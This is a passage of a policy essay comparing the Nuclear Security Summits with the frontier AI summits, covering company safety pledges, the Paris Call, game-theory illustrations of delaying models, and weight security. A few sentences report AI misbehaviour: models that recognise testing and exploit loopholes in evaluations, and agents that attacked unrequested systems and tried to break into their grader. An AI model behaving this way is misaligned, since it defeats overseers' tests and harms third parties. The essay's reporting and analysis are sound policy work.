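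Publishing a promise is also weak evidence that it will last. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, before any of the AI summits. In February 2026 it revised the policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, but it still counts as one of the twelve. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, which arise when a company that stops alone may fall behind competitors that continue. The policy director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never reach a point where anyone had to act.

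The timing of that first policy also limits how much credit the Seoul summit deserves. A few companies already had frameworks or were working on them, and the summit spread the practice and gave it a deadline. The nuclear summits played a similar role for reactor conversions and uranium shipments, many of which had begun years earlier.

Since then, lawmakers have turned part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect a year later. In the EU, companies can show that they meet binding obligations under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. Velasco and colleagues note that the European code built on summit commitments, while Zhang and colleagues describe company frameworks more generally as an influence on all three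 sets of rules.

China has no comparable law covering its signatories, though its regulations already require security assessments before public release. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

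The move from pledge to law is the most encouraging part of the Seoul record. The nuclear implementation statement became binding only where a signatory country changed its own rules, but a legislature can bind AI companies that refused to sign in Seoul as well as those that signed.

### Progress reports

Nuclear summit participants knew when they would next have to report, and nearly all did. The AI series has no equivalent for governments, partly because governments have promised little that anyone could check. The main exceptions are the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up and the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that governments commissioned. That report reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but does not follow up on pledges.

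Velasco and colleagues argue that frequent summits kept participants accountable, citing the promise companies made in Seoul to present frameworks in Paris. This is a fair example of a summit setting a deadline, but the paper was written before the deadline, which eight companies missed. By the Paris summit the agenda had become much wider, and later summits did not follow up on the missed deadline with regular reviews.

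A form for such reports already exists outside the series. Through its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 asks companies to describe their safety practices in a common format, which it updated in May 2026. The leaders' texts from Évian the following month did not mention the process, Tanner and colleagues report. The leaders gave companies no reason to expect consequences for a poor report.

As with the nuclear pledges, outside researchers have done most of the counting, mainly from public documents. Governments, however, have a kind of access that the nuclear researchers never had. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2026 also lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days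 of access before a release, though it doesn't directly mention testing. The results of this work go to American officials, and no summit receives a summary to compare with what companies promised in Seoul.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting took place between the New Delhi and Geneva summits and was not part of the main series, but the Call is the nearest thing in AI diplomacy to a gift basket.

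The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups also supported the declaration. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, one fewer than the Canadian version, because it left out the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

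The most useful nuclear comparison is INFCIRC/869, the IAEA circular with the 2014 statement on strengthening implementation.

| | INFCIRC/869 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 35 states | 6 states and 10 companies |
| Latest list | 39 states by 2020 | 9 states and 9 companies on 10 November 2026 |
| Standard | Existing IAEA guidance | A common framework that the signatories still have to establish |
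| Outside review | Peer review missions, held "periodically" | Independent evaluation of models, "where appropriate" |
| Deadline | 2016, for one further action | None |
| Reporting | Optional letters to the IAEA | Publication of test results in a standard format |
| Who can join | Any IAEA member | Open to new endorsements |

The biggest difference is that the standard already existed in 2014. Governments could read in the IAEA's documents what their regulators should require. The signatories of the Paris Call promise to establish a framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Until they write it, nobody can say whether a particular company meets it. In this respect the Call is closer to the Dutch gift basket on nuclear forensics, except that the forensics group had tools ready before its leaders signed.

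Some of the companies' promises go further than those made in Seoul. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Other promises have generous exceptions. Companies will support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The Call also ties compliance to safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which leaves little to comply with in a country that has none. Delegations at the nuclear summits insisted on similar escape clauses.

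Governments promised less than companies did. Their most concrete commitment is to offer secure channels for employees and others who want to report serious risks. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about incidents quickly and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not commit to setting one up. The Jordanian basket on smuggling would be a better nuclear model for this part, because it named the states responsible for each task and gave them two years.

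CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The signatories did not agree on a common limit for unacceptable risk. CeSIA's criticism is correct, though INFCIRC/869 also had no way to punish a government that ignored it. The lack of any deadline may do more harm, because critics cannot yet hold the signatories to a date, as they could with the Dutch and their isotope plant.

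Missing signatories are a familiar problem too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, nor Google and Meta, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. Non-signatories can still make other commitments, as Google DeepMind did when it agreed to let the US government evaluate its models.

The Call also attracted fewer governments than a more general appeal had seven weeks earlier. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Three more countries joined the Paris list within a day, whereas the nuclear statement gained its first new signatory a year after it was published as a circular. But those three may have needed only final approval at home. The British prime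 minister, for example, had joined the discussion with Macron, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

The IAEA also kept the text of INFCIRC/869 and the letters from new signatories. No organisation does this for the Paris Call, and the published versions already differ. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification, an important term in arms control. A permanent host could at least maintain a single text and list of signatories.

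### Keeping the series going

No single team has run the AI summits. Each new host has had to organise a complex event quickly and find out what had been promised at the previous summit. Velasco and colleagues recommend three remedies. A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, while each host added its own staff. Three successive hosts would agree on a shared agenda, as countries holding the EU's rotating presidency do for 18 months at a time. Officials would also meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier commitments.

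The nuclear series had informal versions of all three, though Russia complained that the three host countries had special rights. Under the AI proposal, the group of three would change with every summit, which should make the same complaint less convincing.

Preparations for Geneva already follow some of this advice. Velasco and colleagues wanted hosts to be known two years in advance, and the Swiss government declared its interest almost exactly two years before the summit, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). According to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government worked closely with India on the preparations and had secured funding by January 2026. At the New Delhi summit, President Guy Parmelin also promised to collaborate with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Switzerland could not have hosted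 under the memo's plan, however, because only the core group of leading AI countries may host and Switzerland is not in it. The memo also recommends neutral venues, and Geneva is an obvious one.

Ten months before the Geneva summit, the Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the summit is expected to cost nearly six million francs and that sponsors are to have no influence over it. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants developing countries to have a part in AI and its governance to be practical, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

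Outside experts gave the Swiss similar advice. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report on a round table in Zurich, recommends concentrating on tools that remain useful after the summit. That is sensible, since the training centres and converted reactors of the nuclear series outlasted its communiqués. But the nuclear organisers had asked their guests for specific steps, and a theme as wide as innovation and trust gives officials little help in deciding what to ask of each government.

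The AI series also has no planned end, so hosts can always use the next summit as a deadline. The nuclear series lost that option when it ended in 2016, and the Contact Group faded without it. But in an open-ended series, governments never have to decide who should take over the work, and leaders may lose interest before they do. The interval between AI summits has grown each time, from about six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. Leaders met every two years on nuclear security and were bored by the time of the fourth summit. The annual meeting that Velasco and colleagues propose would need to offer leaders more to keep their interest.

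### Possible heirs

The organisers of the nuclear summits handed their work to existing organisations that had staff and, in most cases, included both Russia and the United States. No agency like the IAEA exists for AI, but several newer bodies could each take on part of the work.

| Body | Participants | What it could take over | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU in early 2025 | Common tests of frontier models | China was not a member |
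| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | A regular political meeting | Mandate for only one more session |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Shared evidence about risks | Makes no policy recommendations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Technical cooperation and access to AI | Led by China, as a rival to existing bodies |
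| G20 | Most of the largest economies | Attention from leaders | AI is one subject among many |

The network of safety institutes is the best candidate for the technical work. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it brings together government bodies that research and test AI models. The signatories of the Paris Call want it to help make test results comparable between countries. It could also maintain the common framework they have promised to write. But its members can only advise, and Velasco and colleagues warn that China and others outside the network might feel excluded if the summits relied on it too heavily. The nuclear summits' joint pledges ran into the same problem in Vienna.

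The UN Global Dialogue has the opposite strengths. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and any UN member could take part, so it would be hard to call it a club. The United States sent only a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and growth. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after its second session, in New York in May 2027. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants saw the first session as a real opening for developing countries, while others found it abstract.

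The UN's scientific panel is more secure, with a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the Dialogue. They made no recommendations, because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel could tell a summit which risks are growing, but it would have to be less cautious to judge whether governments or companies had kept their promises.

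China and the United States are building separate groups. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership of 24 signatories that mainly aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither group is likely to become the successor to a summit series that both countries attended. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism avoided this problem for years by having Russian and American co-chairs.

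Both countries do belong to the G20, and Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 already has sherpas and an annual leaders' meeting, so it could give the technical bodies the political deadline they lack. The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September 2026, and in Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) the French foreign minister recalls an unprecedented series of events there. The Council has more legal power than the G20 because it can bind every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540, but China and the United States can each veto its resolutions.

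On 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, as Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports. This would be a new arrangement rather than a handover to an existing one, and unlike the Paris Call, it has a deadline. Trump had rejected global regulation days earlier, and Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. If governments want something to succeed the summits, they could start to write its mandate at the New York session in May and the Geneva summit in June, which both fall within the year.

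## How frontier AI differs from nuclear material as a subject for summits

The Nuclear Security Summits relied on voluntary pledges, and Tobey explains why governments were willing to make them. A state that guards its uranium better becomes somewhat safer even if no other state does, and it loses nothing to its rivals by going first. The cost is tiny compared with the damage of a nuclear attack, and small even compared with most nuclear facilities' operating budgets. Tobey contrasts this with arms control, trade and cuts in carbon emissions, where a state that acts alone may become weaker or less competitive. Frontier AI developers often face a similar risk, because a company that holds back a stronger model to make it safer can lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that does not.

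### Giving up spare uranium

In an example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, each have some spare HEU at an old research reactor. A state that gives up its HEU loses 1 point for shipping the material and converting the reactor, but gains 4 points because thieves can no longer steal it. The other state gains 2 points because terrorists might have used the stolen uranium there.

| Illustration, invented numbers | B keeps its HEU | B gives up its HEU |
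|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its HEU** | A 0, B 0 | A 2, B 3 |
| **A gives up its HEU** | A 3, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

A is 3 points better off without its uranium, whatever B does. A would like B to act too, but it can give up its own uranium without waiting for a treaty, inspectors or proof of B's good faith.

The choice was not always this easy, or states would have given up their spare uranium long before 2010. Many officials thought nuclear theft was implausible. If A's officials think removal is worth only half a point to their country, they see a net loss and keep the uranium, even though B would gain 2 points from its removal. A summit can help here without requiring A to trust a rival. Briefings may persuade the leader that the danger is real, a meeting with Obama may add a reward, or another government may pay for the removal, as the United States and Britain partly did for Ukraine.

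### Delaying a stronger model

Now suppose that two companies have each built a stronger AI model. Each can release its model immediately or spend several more months making it safer. If they release at the same time, now or later, each earns 10 points. If only one releases now, it earns 14 and its competitor earns 6. Accidents and misuse also hurt both companies, whichever model causes them. Each company expects to lose 6 points this way if both release now, 4 if only one does, and 1 if both wait.

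| Illustration, invented numbers | B releases now | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | A 4, B 4 | A 10, B 2 |
| **A delays** | A 2, B 10 | A 9, B 9 |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and get 4 points each. If both had waited, each would have got 9. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not change the points, so each company has a reason to break it and to expect the other to do the same. A penalty of more than 2 points for early release would solve the problem, but the nuclear summits never had penalties.

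The result depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose releasing first wins only 2.5 points from the competitor instead of 4. A company that breaks a joint delay then gets 8.5 points, less than the 9 it would get by waiting. A company that waits alone gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get by releasing too. Each company wants to wait if it is sure the other will. Summits would be more useful in this case, because the companies would need only reliable information about each other, not penalties. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ from one model to the next.

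### Restraint by one company

Anthropic has acted in line with both sides of this argument. In February 2026 it dropped its conditional commitment to pause, citing the kind of collective action problem in the example, but it still delayed its next model in November.

Between these decisions, in late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed.

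In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei said that the limits needed the whole industry and that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The evaluators could help with coordination by confirming that companies were keeping their word.

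In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition pushes companies to be careless but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive made the request. A leader has the most to gain from a rule that freezes the companies' ranking, so competitors may suspect its motives even if the proposal is sound.

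On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

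So a company can slow down alone, but this case suggests it will slow down less than its chief executive thinks the whole industry should. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and attributes the gap to investors and the race with other developers. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer. He also calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

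Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers the prisoner's dilemma with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this recruiting advantage would reward the company that waits alone, and a reward of more than 2 points would make waiting the better choice. But the evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in Anthropic's reputation. A competitor also gives up much less by copying a published risk assessment than by copying a delay of several months.

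Lifland and colleagues give another reason why going first may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less advanced models and methods to steal, and weaker models to "distil", which means training their own model on another model's outputs. This partly answers the fear that China would overtake, but only while Chinese developers depend on American work. It does not help an American company that waits while another American company continues, which is why the proposal is for national rules. Amodei also asked Congress for such rules in November, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

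### Material that can be counted and removed

Once Ukraine's last HEU had left for Russia, the government could not easily reverse the step. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that promises to delete a dangerous model can't prove that no copy remains, and if it has already published the weights, it can't recall them. National commitments would be less useful for AI because a government can't remove the danger from its territory with a single shipment.

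The chips that developers use to train models are easier to count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that their supply is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civil and military uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Training a frontier model also requires data centres so large and expensive that regulators could focus on five to ten companies.

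Belfield describes how an auditor could check for undeclared training without reading anyone's data. The auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Governments could pledge at a summit to register their most advanced chips or allow such audits. Others could then verify the pledge better than outsiders ever verified how uranium was guarded.

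However, the number of chips a company has indicates what it could build, not whether the result is dangerous. Nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk magazine that observers can find large computing clusters but struggle to tell whether their users are doing good or harm. HEU is dangerous whoever holds it, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or one that helps with cyberattacks. Belfield's plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power. He accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites.

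### Companies as owners

Governments own much of the world's nuclear material and license the companies that hold the rest, so a president could promise to remove material and order officials to do it. Companies build frontier models, and most leaders at AI summits have no leading developer in their country. This weakens the leaders' pledges and the work of their sherpas. A sherpa can press a ministry but lacks that influence over a company, whose managers answer to a board and investors.

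Those investors may be more patient than managers fear. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares fell below the issue price later that month. They rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gave no sign that a six-week delay would lower the share price.

Political leaders can still get promises from companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, and that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The meeting produced signatures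 from important companies, which many summits of governments could not do, but it left the companies to check themselves.

Governments were able to control nuclear material even when it was privately owned. Tobey recalls that after a large quantity of HEU disappeared in the United States in 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission required private holders to secure such material for the first time. Governments can similarly pass laws for AI companies, as California and the European Union have begun to do. A leader whose government already licensed or inspected AI developers would have more to offer at a summit.

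### Remedies and tests

According to Tobey, the nuclear summits depended on conditions that are unlikely to come together again, including "a ready agenda of necessary and feasible actions." Engineers already knew how to convert most research reactors, and many projects needed only money or a signature.

AI developers have no comparable list of proven remedies. Robichaud explains that the IAEA can help countries run reactors safely because experts agree on what safe operation and failure look like. For AI, he found no agreement on which activities are unsafe or whether anyone should monitor them. Researchers have since developed many tests for AI models, but the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised that they were being tested and more often exploited loopholes in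 the tests. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore pass.

This weakens measures that depended on a common standard, such as joint pledges to follow IAEA guidance and visits by foreign experts. A visiting expert could compare a site's fences and guards with written recommendations, but an evaluator who finds nothing wrong with an AI model may be looking at a safe model or one that behaves well only when it is being tested. Governments can set a deadline for publishing test results, but that doesn't ensure that researchers will have found a test that works by then.

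Amodei thinks that slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to show the important problems. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models were capable of deception and cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable, but the benefit of a delay depends on research that may fail, whereas a state that shipped out its HEU knew what security benefit to expect. The nearest nuclear parallel is the joint pledge on new reactor fuel, where governments cooperated willingly but still had to wait for engineers to develop the fuel.

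### Agreement about the threat

Almost every government at the nuclear summits could agree that terrorists should not get hold of highly enriched uranium, which made a common communiqué possible. Governments disagree more about the danger from frontier AI. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still struggling to find consensus in September 2026, when the leading developers supported Amodei's call.

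One difference is that AI has not had a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Robichaud notes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons developed after people had seen the suffering they caused. Amodei points to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. He fears that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. But he admits that people can easily dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

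Governments were also divided over nuclear terrorism, and some doubted that it was their problem. Sceptical governments made pledges at the summits anyway, because they lost little by giving up uranium they did not need. A government that doubts the danger from AI would have to give up growth or military strength if it agreed to slow AI development. Disagreement about a threat therefore hinders a summit more when the proposed measures require governments to give up something they value.

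Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The nuclear organisers had an easier choice, because better locks and fewer stores of HEU would have been useful even if the terrorist threat had been smaller than they feared.

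### Two years between meetings

The interval between nuclear summits suited the work. Ukraine needed almost two years to remove its HEU, and the material remained equally dangerous throughout. Officials could therefore make a promise at one summit and report on it at the next without having to reconsider what the promise meant.

AI models change much more between summits than nuclear material does. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. At that rate, the tasks would become more than four times as long in the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, and growth has probably been faster. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The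 Straits Times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

The two-year progress report would be the practice least suited to this speed. By the time a government reported on tests of one model, developers might have replaced it several times. It would be better to tie a promise to an event than to a fixed schedule. Amodei's proposed law, for example, would make companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. A summit could adopt such a rule once and leave officials to apply it between meetings. More frequent summits would not solve the problem, because leaders had already tired of meeting every two years for the nuclear summits.

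### AI measures that help whoever takes them

Delaying a model is the hardest safety measure to secure through voluntary pledges. Other measures are more like guarding uranium because they benefit the company or government that adopts them even if its rivals do nothing. The table compares what a company or government could gain and lose by taking each of five measures alone.

| Measure | Gain from acting alone | Possible loss |
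|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Thieves can't take a valuable product | Staff time and slower work |
| Build a government testing institute | Officials understand the models used in their country | Cost only |
| Let outside evaluators into a company | Earlier discovery of problems and more public trust | Some risk to trade secrets |
| Report incidents | Advice, and warnings if others report too | Bad publicity and legal trouble |
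| Delay a stronger model | More time for safety work | Customers, staff and investors |

Protecting model weights is the closest match to securing nuclear material. The research institute RAND has already defined a standard with five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to resist attacks by the most capable states. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Anthropic says it has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, partly because the delay freed staff to look for them. Companies could pledge at a summit to reach a given level by a set date, much as states promised better protection for radioactive sources.

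Governments share a narrower interest in securing AI models than they did in securing uranium. The United States and Russia both wanted to keep highly enriched uranium away from terrorists, and neither needed to steal the other's. However, a government whose companies are behind in AI may benefit from weak security at foreign developers. The United States and China could agree to protect models from criminals and terrorists, but they would be less likely to help each other stop state espionage.

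Incident reporting is also an imperfect fit for AI, because a company that reports an accident bears the embarrassment while its competitors learn from it. A confidential channel can reduce that embarrassment. In November Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, following a Chinese state visit in September. Such a channel could give each government warnings it would not otherwise get, without requiring either to slow down its own companies.

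Testing capacity is easier to build alone. A government learns something useful from its own institute even if no other country has one, and it can later share methods or train foreign experts, as the nuclear training centres did. More institutes could try different methods and find one another's mistakes, though this would not settle whether the tests are reliable.

The nuclear organisers had also chosen the parts of their subject that suited voluntary pledges. The summits left military stocks out of their practical work. Rivals compete over warheads, so proposals for disarmament summits face much the same incentives as proposals to delay AI. AI hosts could similarly concentrate on security, testing and warnings about incidents. But the nuclear organisers could leave the competitive part to established arms control talks, and no such talks exist for the pace of frontier AI, which many people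 in the industry now consider the main danger.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint collection and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then followed up their references. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make explicit recommendations. She divides the works into four groups.

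| Subject | Nuclear precedents | A lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | The wartime bomb project and the first plans for international control | Secrets leak, so researchers should not postpone safety work until powerful AI is close |
| International security | The arms race and deterrence | Competition is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched |
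| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Checking compliance may be manageable if it concentrates on chips |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers should show in advance that risks are below a set limit |

Critics often say that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz summarizes their argument that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies play a large part in developing it, that people disagree about its dangers, and that nobody knows how quickly it will advance. Many of the works she reviews accept these points and oppose simply copying the IAEA.

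Hatz replies that researchers can learn from the differences. If a policy worked for nuclear material because of a feature AI lacks, they learn what to avoid or what they would need to replace. She cites the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. The United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason, a risk that is also relevant to Amodei's wish to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on it. Hatz adds that nuclear history provides concepts for analysing competition and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously.

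Her argument is convincing against critics who would reject the comparison altogether, but less convincing as evidence that the comparison leads to good policy. She left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, so writers who think it misleading had little chance of being counted. The number of works shows that the approach is popular but doesn't show whether its advice would work. Some of the researchers she cites also warn that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun to find out which decisions mattered.

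A critic could add that policymakers may remember the IAEA but forget how AI differs from nuclear material, because "an IAEA for AI" is a much simpler message than an explanation of why inspecting software is harder than weighing uranium. The choice of precedent also matters. Hatz's chapter discusses weapons programmes, treaties, inspectors and reactor safety, but not the Nuclear Security Summits. Most of those cases involve rivals who feared falling behind or regulators who could give orders. The summits dealt with governments that could safely act first and that nobody could compel, so they offer better guidance on protecting model weights than on slowing a race.
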